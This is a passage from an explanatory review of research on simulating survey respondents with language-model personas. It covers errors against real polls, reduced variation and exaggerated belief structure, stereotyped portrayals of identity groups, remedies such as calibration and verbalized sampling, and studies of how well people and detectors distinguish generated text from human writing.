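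A question about something that happened after a model's training is a better test. Morris asked about a recent proposal to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. In the real survey, 28% supported it, 43% wanted to leave the rules unchanged and 29% didn't know. GPT-4o-mini's personas split 59%, 41% and 0%, a total variation distance of 31 points. Most personas supported the proposal, while more real respondents opposed it than supported it. The question was also unusual because opinion did not divide neatly by party and many people had no opinion. In the 2026 test, GPT-5.4 was off by only 4.6 points on whether military operations against Iran were a good use of taxpayers' money, a recent but partisan subject. New questions seem to be hardest when a person's party is a weak guide to their answer.

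The missing "don't know" answers guarantee a large error on some questions. If 29% of the public answer "don't know" and no persona does, the total variation distance must be at least 29 points, however well the model predicts the other answers. In 2026, Morris and colleagues dealt with this by telling GPT-5.4 roughly how often people say "don't know" to different kinds of question. This correction is sensible, but it means the researchers supplied part of the result.

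### Errors that cancel out

An estimate for a whole population can also be accurate when the estimates for groups within it are far off, as in the example from Hullman and colleagues of donors from two parties. This happened often in the data from Shor and colleagues. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a median error of 6.7 points for the whole population, but 12 points for Democrats, 15 for independents and 25 for Republicans. Every model had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. In the June 2026 test, the average error was 6.6 points overall and 10 to 14 points for each of the three party groups.

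Simulation would be especially valuable for small groups, which are hard to reach with ordinary polls. Shor and colleagues conclude that models do worse on rare groups, but their figures only weakly support this. GPT-3.5, the only model for which they report this comparison, had an average error of 27 points for the survey's 121 Black Republicans and 29.5 for Republicans as a whole, so party made more difference than rarity. Ma and colleagues likewise found that, contrary to the usual expectation, white, wealthier and better-educated respondents were slightly harder to simulate than others.

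Simulations sometimes exaggerate how far a group leans and sometimes understate it, partly because of how researchers collect the answers. Verasight's August 2025 test asked the model for each persona's most likely answer. If every member of a group has a 70% chance of disapproving of the president, that method makes the whole group disapprove. Simulated disapproval of Trump among Black Americans was 85%, compared with an actual 70%. The June 2026 test avoided this problem by collecting probabilities, but it understated how far Democrats lean left and Republicans lean right. Separate statistical models filled in party, ideology and past vote, so they may also have created too many people with inconsistent politics.

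The order in which a persona lists its traits can change a simulation's results. Shor and colleagues had GPT-3.5 simulate the same 200 people 100 times, shuffling only the order of their traits. Estimated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. Across the 30 policies, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates ranged from 6 to 20 points. Later models may be less sensitive, but researchers face similar choices about how to set up any model. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025), the set-up that came closest on congressional voting was the worst on presidential approval. Election results are among the few public benchmarks available, but matching one would therefore not show that a simulation works for other questions.

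### Richer personas

Companies that sell simulated samples argue that tests using a handful of demographic traits are unfair, because their own personas contain much more. Adding relevant information does help. When Morris and Leff added each person's coffee habits, the error fell from 20 points to 9 on how Starbucks' prices compare with other chains', and from 18 to 11 on preferences among invented autumn drinks. Even so, none of the simulated answers put Starbucks' prices at about the same level as its rivals', as some real customers did.

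When Morris and colleagues added a summary of current news to the prompts, the personas' answers moved towards the national opinion the summary described, and accuracy fell on most questions. Asking GPT-5.4 to reason through each profile before answering worked better and reduced the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

Records of people's behaviour are an attractive source of detail because companies already have them. In *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?*, the marketing-data company StatSocial claims an average error of 3.3 points for its behavioural digital twins on core subjects such as shopping, sport and health. But by its own count, only 48% of its validation surveys had an error below 5 points. Its benchmarks are mostly about consumer behaviour, which such records may predict better than they predict opinions.

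*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated samples on opinion surveys. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote personas from individuals' film reviews or shopping histories and guessed their demographics. The researchers then picked 30 personas for each demographic group, had the model answer as each of them, and compared the combined answers with the real group's. On the General Social Survey, the total variation distance between the two (lower is closer) was 16.9 points with film-review personas and 16.3 with shopping personas. It was 15.1 when the researchers told the model only one fact about the group, such as its age range.

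Part of the problem was that the model sometimes guessed a person's demographics wrong and put the persona in the wrong group. Lee and colleagues could check this for personas based on other surveys, where they knew the correct demographics. For personas based on one Pew survey, using the correct groups reduced the distance on the General Social Survey from 16.7 to 15.4 points, which was still slightly worse than using one demographic fact.

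Personas built from answers to the same survey did better than the single fact. Lee and colleagues wrote personas from respondents' real demographics and their answers to 80% of the General Social Survey's questions, then predicted their answers to the rest. The improvement was between 0.8 and 2.0 points in all three repetitions. This gain is modest, and it would require interviewing people on most of the survey first.

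A small set of well-chosen questions may be enough for comparisons between countries. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned real people's answers to World Values Survey questions about core values, such as religion and authority, into written personas. They tested 12 recent models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, on ten countries. For most combinations of model and country, these personas predicted the average answers to other questions better than personas based on demographics or nationality. The improvement was largest for countries that are probably rare in training data, such as Ghana. However, the study measured errors in average answers, not in the percentage of people who gave each answer.

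### Calibration and fine-tuning

Abels and colleagues also corrected the percentages, because the simulated answers were too similar to one another. Raising the temperature spreads answers out, but on a scale from 1 to 5 it also pulls the average towards 3. Their method changes the probability $p_k$ of an answer with value $r_k$ to

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} e^{\beta r_k}$$

A higher $T$ spreads the answers out, and $\beta$ shifts them back up or down the scale to restore the original average. With $T$ chosen using human answers to other questions, the spread was much closer to the real one. The correction deliberately leaves the average unchanged, so it cannot fix a model that is wrong about which way opinion leans.

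Correcting the average requires some human answers to the question itself. *Large Language Models for Market Research* proposes adding simulated answers to human data, since replacing the human data introduces bias. In a simple version, researchers survey 500 people and simulate the same 500 along with many thousands of others. Suppose the simulated approval rate is 68% in the large sample and 67% among the 500, but only 54% of the 500 really approve. The model overstates approval by 13 points among the 500, so the corrected estimate for the population is $68 - 13 = 55\%$.

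The correction removes bias even if the model is poor, but the simulation saves money only if it also predicts individuals. If $\rho$ is the correlation between people's real and simulated answers, the best version of this method makes $n$ human respondents as informative as

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

The digital-twin studies by Peng and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.20, at which 1,000 people are worth about 1,040. The interview-based personas of Park and colleagues achieved 0.56 on personality traits, which raises that figure to about 1,460. Errors about individuals may cancel out in a simulated sample, but they still limit how many interviews it can replace. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter announced that the polling company is independently validating the commercial simulations of Simile, the firm that Park co-founded.

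Fine-tuning on survey data is meant to correct the model itself. According to Taday Morocho and colleagues, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained models on national results from global surveys, which brought the simulated percentages closer to the real ones, even for countries and questions outside the training set. However, Abels and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuned models did worse on unseen questions than on familiar ones. Morris cites a study by Kim and Lee in which a fine-tuned model predicted opinions that the survey had not asked about and came within 3 points of the real percentage only about 12% of the time.

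Fine-tuning therefore looks most useful for filling gaps in long-running surveys, where much of the necessary information already exists. It is less helpful for sudden events because, as Morris and colleagues point out, training a model on opinions about something new would require first running the survey that the simulation was supposed to replace.

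## Whether simulated people differ from one another as real people do

A simulated sample can reproduce a survey's percentages and still contain the wrong mix of people. If 60% of a town supports a new tax and 60% supports a new road, those figures don't show whether the same residents support both, or whether most of the support comes from one age group. A simulation that gets these patterns wrong will mislead anyone who studies particular groups or looks for links between opinions.

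### Variation within and between personas

The variance of a set of answers is the sum of two parts. If $Y$ is an answer and $X$ is the persona description, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X])$$

The total variation in a crowd's answers has two parts. Variation within a persona is how much people who fit the same description disagree with each other. Variation between personas is how far apart the average answers for different descriptions are. If a simulated crowd has too little variation within personas and too much between them, the total may still look right.

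In the town where 20 of 100 residents gave each score from 1 to 5 to a plan to close a street, the variance of the scores is 2. If the 50 younger residents gave an average score of 3.4 and the 50 older ones 2.6, age accounts for only 0.16 of that variance, and disagreement within each age group accounts for the other 1.84. In a simulation, two-thirds of the younger personas might answer 4 and the rest 5, while two-thirds of the older ones answer 2 and the rest 1. The average is still 3 and the variance is still 2, but age now accounts for 1.78 of the variance, so the simulated town is much more divided by age than the real one.

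Suchecki and Florès measured both parts for the synthetic respondents they built from European Social Survey participants. Each persona listed 31 attributes of a real person: their country, nine facts about their life and their ratings of 21 personal values. They then used regression to predict the answers to 15 attitude questions from these attributes, separately for the people and for each model. The table shows the average results, with the variance of the real answers to each question set to 1.

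| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation the persona explains | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Remaining variation | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

The models reproduced less than a third of the variation among people with the same description, but made the differences between descriptions two to three times too large. Total variation alone would make Gemini's simulated people seem only slightly less varied than real people. This lack of variation, called under-dispersion, also affected nearly every outcome in the digital-twin studies by Peng and colleagues.

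Some of the remaining variation in people's answers is inconsistency, which no description could predict. But even if inconsistency made up half of the variance in their answers, the personas would explain only 38% of the rest, compared with about 70% of the variance in each model's answers.

The balance varied greatly by question. On whether children should learn obedience, differences between personas produced a variance of 1.22 in both models, more than the total variance among real people. On interest in politics, personas differed less than real people did. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 89% of its personas, while 33% of real respondents gave that answer. A fifth of real respondents were not at all interested, an answer the two models almost never gave.

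The exaggerated differences came largely from attributes that resembled the question. On whether the government should reduce income differences, a persona's belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, but 14% in people's answers, for which country was a better predictor. Suchecki and Florès tested only prompts that listed the personal values immediately before each question, which may have increased the values' influence. Even so, the result suggests that adding details to a persona can make its answers more predictable without making them more individual.

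Models don't always exaggerate group differences. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one detail at a time in the profiles of Lithuanian employees and had 37 models complete the survey again. Switching between manager and non-manager moved the answers by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46, but the effect ranged from 0.18 to 0.98 across models. Switching gender moved the answers by an average of only 0.06, and the survey had found no clear gender difference among real employees. These profiles did not list personal values, which may be one reason the differences were more realistic.

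### The effective number of voices

If members of a crowd tend to make the same errors, adding more members helps less than it would in a random sample of people. Suppose that each persona's answer differs from the population's average by an amount with variance $\sigma^2$, and that these differences have an average correlation of $r$ between any two personas. The error of the crowd's average then has a variance of

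$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)r]$$

With $n$ independent voices, it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The crowd is therefore only as informative as this number of independent voices:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

For 1,000 personas with an average correlation of 0.05, the effective number is $1{,}000 / 50.95$, or about 20. For 10,000 personas it is still about 20, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$. A correlation that would be hard to notice between any two personas therefore makes 98% of the crowd of 1,000 redundant. This limit also explains why Verasight gained almost nothing by going from 500 personas to 5,000.

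Real simulations can be even less informative. Gemini's average answers in the European data missed the real averages by 0.44 standard deviations on a typical question, and GPT-5-mini's missed by 0.50. A random sample of three people would miss by about 0.46, so the 14,000 personas estimated the average opinion about as accurately as three randomly chosen Europeans would. This comparison doesn't measure how many different opinions the crowd contains, since a crowd can cover every opinion and still get the proportions badly wrong.

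### How opinions fit together

Political scientists use the word "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. When constraint is loose, someone who wants lower taxes may or may not want stricter gun laws. In an influential 1964 essay, Philip Converse argued that most people's beliefs are only loosely constrained and that mainly the politically engaged hold consistent ideologies.

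Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared constraint in 28 models and in the 2024 General Social Survey. They gave the models demographic personas and 52 attitude questions, then estimated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions. One measure of constraint was the share of variance along the first principal component, the weighted combination of answers that varies most across respondents. If a single left-right scale determined every answer, this share would be close to 100%. The other measure, "effective dependence", uses the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when the answers are uncorrelated and falls towards 0 as they become easier to predict from each other.

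The simulated publics were substantially more constrained than the real one. When Barrie and Cerina held the persona's traits constant, constraint fell much further in the models than in people. Much of the extra structure therefore came from the demographic descriptions. The simulations also gave too much weight to the main dimension of opinion and missed some of the smaller ones.

Suchecki and Florès found the same loss with another measure, the participation ratio. For $k$ questions whose squared correlations average $\overline{r^2}$, it equals

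$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

The effective number of independent dimensions in the answers to 15 questions can range from 1 to 15. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. These figures correspond to a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 for people and between 0.36 and 0.38 for the models. Each question was sent in a separate request, so the models could not have matched their answers to earlier ones.

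In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) examined US political opinion using personas that included party and ideology. Across three surveys and three models, simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real respondents' opinions, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The most extreme results came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the only frontier model in the study, where the spread of answers within each party was 41% of the human figure. It answered all of a persona's questions in one request, which may have made its answers more consistent, but there is no sign that the problem disappears in more capable models.

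A much simpler method can match the best language models on this kind of test. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that learns how often people give each answer and how strongly answers to different questions are correlated, then generates artificial respondents with the same patterns. It has no information about what the questions mean. They fitted the copula to 163 of the Lithuanian employees in their study and used it to generate answers for the other 100. On a score from 0 to 1 that combined answer frequencies, correlations, reliability and other properties, the copula got 0.82, the best of the 37 language models got 0.81, and the real answers of the same 100 people got 0.89. The classifier that recognised every language model's respondents almost perfectly could not distinguish the copula's respondents from real ones.

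The copula had the advantage of other employees' completed questionnaires, whereas the language models received only profiles. The copula also cannot generate answers to a question that nobody has asked before. When the score gave more weight to group differences and to a chain of effects linking attitudes, engagement and performance, the best language model scored higher than the copula, at 0.80 to 0.70. The comparison is therefore most relevant to companies that already have survey data and want more respondents like those in it. For them, a language model adds little and can create false findings. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven chains of effects that were absent from the human data, and the simulated data showed statistically significant effects in four.

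### Flattening and caricature

Multiple-choice surveys can show only part of how members of a group differ from one another. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared free-text answers from four models with those of 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Questions included what it is like to be a member of the group and what the respondent thinks about immigration. The researchers collected 100 answers from each model for each group and question.

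On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than those of real group members. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. When the models answered as a non-binary person, they often described the same problem of people ignoring their pronouns. Real non-binary participants described more varied experiences, and one used both "he" and "they".

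The models also sometimes answered as an outsider might imagine a group member would. The researchers tested this by asking people to write as members of groups they didn't belong to. When the models played non-binary people or people with impaired vision, their answers were often closer to these imitations than to what members of those groups wrote. Playing a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it might view immigration differently because it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because online text rarely states its author's identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" appears at least as often in text about the group as in text by its members. Replacing the group label with a name typical of the group made the answers of Black personas more like those of real group members, though not in every case.

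The four models date from 2023 or earlier, but *A Tale of Two Identities* found similar caricatures in somewhat newer ones. It compared 1,512 personas written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with human-written descriptions. The models mentioned race far more prominently than the people did and overused culturally coded language. Flattening and caricature can therefore occur together, as members of a group can sound alike by repeating the same supposed marks of their identity.

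### Similar wording and ideas

To compare free-text answers at scale, researchers usually convert each one into an embedding and calculate the similarity of every pair, where 1 means the same and 0 means unrelated. The simplest measure of diversity is the average distance between pairs. Another is the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct texts a collection effectively contains. If $K$ is the table of similarities among $n$ texts and $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

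$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

A hundred identical texts score 1, and a hundred unrelated texts score 100. Two texts with a similarity of 0.8 count as about 1.4.

*Artificial Hivemind* used such similarities to argue that models repeat themselves and each other. When one model answered the same open-ended request 50 times, its replies had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

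But a similarity above 0.8 is fairly common even between replies that express different ideas. In the stricter comparison by Schaeffer and colleagues, 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, though pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for 750 metaphors about time and counted the different ideas. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies, and among replies that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of different metaphors was 1.86. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and neither study asked people for metaphors.

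Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested what increases the range of opinions in a simulation. Seven models answered 100 questions from real users, on subjects such as religion and gender politics. Each of the 20 personas was described at four levels of detail, from one sentence giving the person's occupation to a 150-word life story. Another AI model extracted the separate opinions from each answer, so that differences in format would not count as differences in opinion.

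The sentence about occupation produced most of the gain in diversity. Adding age, race, gender and location reduced diversity in three of the seven models, perhaps because these details led to more stereotyped answers. Asking the models to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect, nor did raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 have much. Simulating more people widened the range of opinions more than describing the same people in more detail did.

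The opinions that personas expressed also depended on the format of the conversation. Some personas answered follow-up questions in an interview, and others took part in a group discussion. After allowing for chance, about half of the opinion types found in one format were missing from the other. Full life stories increased the number of opinion types by 82% in interviews but by only 15% in discussions, where the personas could read each other's answers and tended to converge. Yao measured only the range of opinions and had no human answers for comparison, so a crowd could score well by giving fringe views as much space as common ones.

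### Why training narrows the output

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards a model for predicting likely text. That explanation seems incomplete, because a model minimises its prediction error on ordinary text by learning the whole distribution of possible continuations, including rare ones, rather than by always choosing the most common. Later stages of training better explain the loss of variety.

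In preference training, human raters compare replies and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. The usual method balances a reply's expected rating $R(y)$ against a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. If $p(y)$ is the earlier probability of a reply and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from Zhang and colleagues of typicality bias, which means that raters tend to favour text that was already likely under the earlier model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If this bias adds $\alpha \ln p(y)$ to the rating, equally good replies end up with probabilities proportional to $p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$. With an exponent of 3, for example, three equally good replies that start with probabilities of 50%,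 30% and 20% end up with 78%, 17% and 5%. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the raters really do have this preference.

Training on problems with checkable answers can narrow a model's output for a different reason. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a method with a small early lead appears more often, so it is reinforced more and becomes more common still. This happens even though every correct solution earns the same reward, because the model can only learn from the solutions it tries. Rare methods eventually almost stop appearing, which makes the loss hard to reverse. The paper studies problem-solving rather than opinions, so its relevance to personas is uncertain.

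Later training can severely impair a model's ability to choose at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among several options and got the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the preferred option's log-probability exceeded the next one's by more than 14, or odds of over a million to one. A temperature of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The models could still describe the correct distribution when asked, and some remedies use this ability.

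### Remedies

Adding random variation is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't create distinct people. Bang and colleagues tested higher temperatures, instructions to avoid stereotypes, and longer backstories. All three weakened the excessive correlations between opinions, mainly by making each persona's answers less stable. With the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, these personas switched sides on an issue 15% to 18% of the time when asked twice, whereas real respondents did so 8% of the time over ten days. When the researchers forced the personas to answer consistently, most of the improvement disappeared.

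Bang and colleagues instead propose **latent-predisposition personas**, which differ in lasting ways from others in the same party. The software randomly assigns each persona a level of interest in politics, the importance it places on each of six values, and positions on particular issues relative to the party's usual view. Following Converse, the method makes personas with less interest in politics depart from the party line more often. It then makes each persona's answers more consistent and adjusts the totals to match published results for each party.

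The researchers measured the distance between the simulated and real correlations on one survey, where two samples of real people differed by 1.10. With Qwen at 90% of human consistency, the new personas scored 1.65 and the best alternative scored 2.15, so the new method removed about half of the alternative's error above 1.10. It also had the lowest error in the other five combinations of survey and open-weight model. The method requires researchers to name each issue in advance and to already have the survey's overall results by party. On GPT-6.1-Sol, a simple instruction to hold mixed views did better than the new method when both used those results. Because the deviations are random, they make the crowd more realistic but don't make any persona more accurate about a real individual.

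**Verbalized sampling** asks a model for several possible answers with a probability for each, and software then draws one at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five coffee jokes with their probabilities instead of a single joke. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) applied the method to survey questions from Turkey using three models. The simulated percentages moved 7 to 10 points closer to the real ones in total variation distance, but the spread of answers rose from about half the human level to between 1.26 and 1.37 times that level. A further correction that kept the average fixed reduced the spread to 1.11 times the human level.

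Leakage may explain part of that accuracy, since the method also came within about 5 points of a past Turkish election result that was well known before the model's training. Özkan also changed details of the personas to see whether the answers changed sensibly. An irrelevant change moved average opinion more (1.49 points on a ten-point scale) than a relevant one (1.13 points). The method's estimates for subgroups therefore deserve much less trust than its national percentages.

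**Distribution-first simulation** uses these percentages to build a crowd. The model gives the distribution for the whole population in a single request, and the software then assigns each persona an answer that fits both its profile and that distribution. Asking each persona separately, the usual approach, can produce an extreme consensus. In Özkan's tests, an average of 69% of separately simulated personas chose the most popular option, compared with 36% in the distribution the model gave directly. When separate personas voted in the simulated election, the largest party received 88% of the vote instead of its real 42.6%.

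The new approach requires one request per question, regardless of the crowd's size. But a separate distribution for each question doesn't show which opinions occur together in the same person. That depends entirely on how the software assigns the answers, so a crowd could match the real percentages on every question and still fail the tests of belief structure.

**Mixing models** cancels out their errors only if those errors differ. In the data from Suchecki and Florès, Gemini and GPT-5-mini erred in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions. Both overstated people's interest in politics and their willingness to take responsibility for climate change. A crowd drawn equally from the two would miss the real averages by 0.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 for Gemini alone. The benefit would be large only on a few questions where the models erred in opposite directions, such as whether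 most people can be trusted.

When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged all 37 models' answers for each employee, the result scored 0.56, lower than any single model, because averaging removed much of the difference between individuals. Keeping each model's respondents separate within a larger sample would avoid that loss.

Fine-tuning on human answers can correct a model whose simulated people vary too little or too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models start out more varied than the human data, and that training can bring these models closer to it too. But the benefit may not extend to everyone the model simulates. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes training Bielik-11B, a Polish model, on the five demographic groups whose answers it matched worst. Its error fell by 16.8%, and all five groups improved. The worst-matched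 groups were older Americans before the training and older Chinese people afterwards.

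## Whether a single generated voice can be told from a human one

Even when the members of a simulated crowd are too alike, someone who reads only one of them can mistake it for a human. To judge whether a single message was generated, people rely on their impression of the writing, while automatic classifiers (AI detectors) calculate a score from the text. Either can be right by luck, so a result means little without knowing how accurate guessing would be.

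### How to score a judge

If half of the texts in a test are generated, guessing is right 50% of the time. Accuracy can mislead when the mixture is uneven. If 98% of the texts are generated, a judge who always answers "machine" is right 98% of the time without any skill. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate, which is the share of generated texts that the judge catches, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of human texts that the judge wrongly flags.

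A detector flags every text that scores above some threshold. Jabarian and Imas (2025) explain in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that a lower threshold catches more generated text but also wrongly flags more human writing, so the right setting depends on which mistake is worse. The AUROC, a measure of detector performance that doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

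### Human judges

Most people do little better than guessing when they try to tell generated text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which 4,600 participants identified generated self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy. In another study, training raised people's accuracy only to about 55%. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) also found that 1,054 participants could not distinguish generated news from human-written news, but this is weak evidence because only about 2% of the items were human-written.

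People who often use language models for writing are much better at recognizing generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), nine annotators judged articles of under 1,000 words, half of them generated. The four who did not use language models for writing caught 57% of the generated articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones. The five who often did caught 93% of the generated articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. A majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, even though the researchers had disguised some of the generated ones.

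The inexperienced annotators treated any neutral tone or unusual word as a sign of AI. The experienced ones knew which words the models overused, and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. But this knowledge can go out of date. One of the five experienced annotators caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model. Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five because they resembled an annotator who had already done well, so the result shows what skilled readers can do but not how common they are.

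Online discussions are harder to judge than articles. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit conversations on the same topic, one real and one generated. Participants picked the real one 61% of the time. Accuracy was 66% against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama 3 70B, and longer conversations were not reliably easier. About half of the 58 most accurate participants said the generated comments lacked sarcasm, irony or humour. Others mentioned formality and too much agreement and explanation. The models had only minimal instructions and no personas, so better prompting might have removed some of these clues.

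Giving the model a persona made a large difference in a live version of the test, described in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Each participant exchanged messages with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, or 15 in a second experiment, then decided which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it had no persona. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, attributes the success to humanlike mistakes rather than displays of knowledge.

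A generated text can fool people and still differ from human writing. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,824 people in *Beyond pass or fail*. Participants read a short story about deception, irony or a misunderstanding, then one human and one generated answer to a question about it. When they had to pick the generated answer, their sensitivity (0 means guessing) was 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5. When they had to pick the human answer, it was 1.10 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for GPT-5.

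GPT-5 was a far better judge of the same material, with a sensitivity of about 2 on both tasks. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation, typing errors and length was right 92.5% of the time on the newer model's answers, compared with 98.3% on GPT-4's. This suggests that the newer model's answers were somewhat closer to human ones, but they still contained plenty of evidence that most people did not use.

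### The computational Turing test

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, looked for this kind of evidence in social media replies. They had nine open-weight models imitate particular users by writing one-sentence replies to real messages from X, Bluesky and Reddit. They then trained a classifier to separate each model's replies from an equal number of human ones, and tested it on replies not used in training.

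When the models had a persona description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. The description barely helped the replies pass as human, and sometimes made them slightly easier to detect. Real examples of the user's writing and related earlier posts helped more, and the best set-ups lowered accuracy to between 75% and 85% for the models that were hardest to detect. Picking the most human-looking of several candidate replies usually lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, but never brought it down to 50%.

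The persona that worked well in the live conversations may have removed the clues people look for while leaving others that a classifier can use. Toxicity, which assistant models tend to avoid, was one of the most useful clues in the replies on all three platforms. Hashtags and emojis helped identify the models on X at first, but mattered less after better prompting. Average word length then became the most useful clue, and differences in emotional language remained in several models. A 70-billion-parameter model was no harder to detect than much smaller ones, and models without instruction training were harder to detect than those with it.

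Pagan and colleagues also found that replies harder to detect as AI-generated were less similar in meaning to what the real user had written, which matters more for research than for deception.

Most of the models were small, so their results may understate what larger models can do. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), fine-tuning on real tweets made generated tweets harder for people to identify. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the largest training set also lowered classifiers' accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points. Fine-tuning had mixed effects in the computational Turing test, perhaps because the models were smaller or the training data more limited.

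### Short messages and unfamiliar text

The classifiers in the computational Turing test trained on replies from the same model they had to detect, an advantage that platforms rarely have. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), the best detector had an AUROC of 0.97 on posts like those in its training data, but only 0.71 on posts from real social bots in a separate dataset.

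Short messages cause a further problem, which Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out mathematically. Many detectors give each token a score and take the average. An average over fewer tokens varies more, so more human texts land above the threshold by chance. If a threshold sits $z$ standard deviations above the human average for texts of $n_0$ tokens, the false-positive rate for texts of $n$ tokens is

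$$1 - \Phi\left(z\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A false-positive rate of 1% corresponds to a $z$ of 2.33. For texts a quarter as long, the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and the rate rises to 12%.

The formula assumes that the average human score is the same at every length. Of the three older detectors that Janga and Zhan tested, this was true only of Binoculars, which flagged 29% of 10-token human passages when its threshold was set for a 5% false-positive rate at 200 tokens. For the other two, the average human score fell in short texts, so a threshold set the same way flagged under 2% of short human texts, but the detectors could no longer catch generated ones.

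With a separate threshold for each passage length, Binoculars kept its false-positive rate near 5%, but the share of generated passages it caught fell from 59% at 200 tokens to 11% at 10 tokens. False positives also varied with the kind of text. At 50 tokens, a single threshold wrongly flagged 13% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages.

Commercial detectors do much better on short text. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, the detector Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of human Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, and missed no more than 0.5% of generated ones. Its performance largely held up on passages under 50 words. An older open detector flagged 31% of the human reviews. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the same passages they used to score it, so all of these figures make the detectors look somewhat better than they are. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that a later version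 of Pangram did especially poorly on short passages of mathematical writing.

For *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) rewrote real social media posts about disasters with a small model and tested 14 detector set-ups that had no training on such posts. The detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.52, about the same as guessing. Training raised another detector's AUROC to 0.73 at separating original posts from factual generated ones, but a classifier that used only seven surface features of the text reached 0.78 on the same comparison. When the researchers evened out differences in features such as punctuation and hashtags, the trained detector fell to 0.59, so much of what it had learned was evidently specific to how the dataset was made.

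### Results on current models

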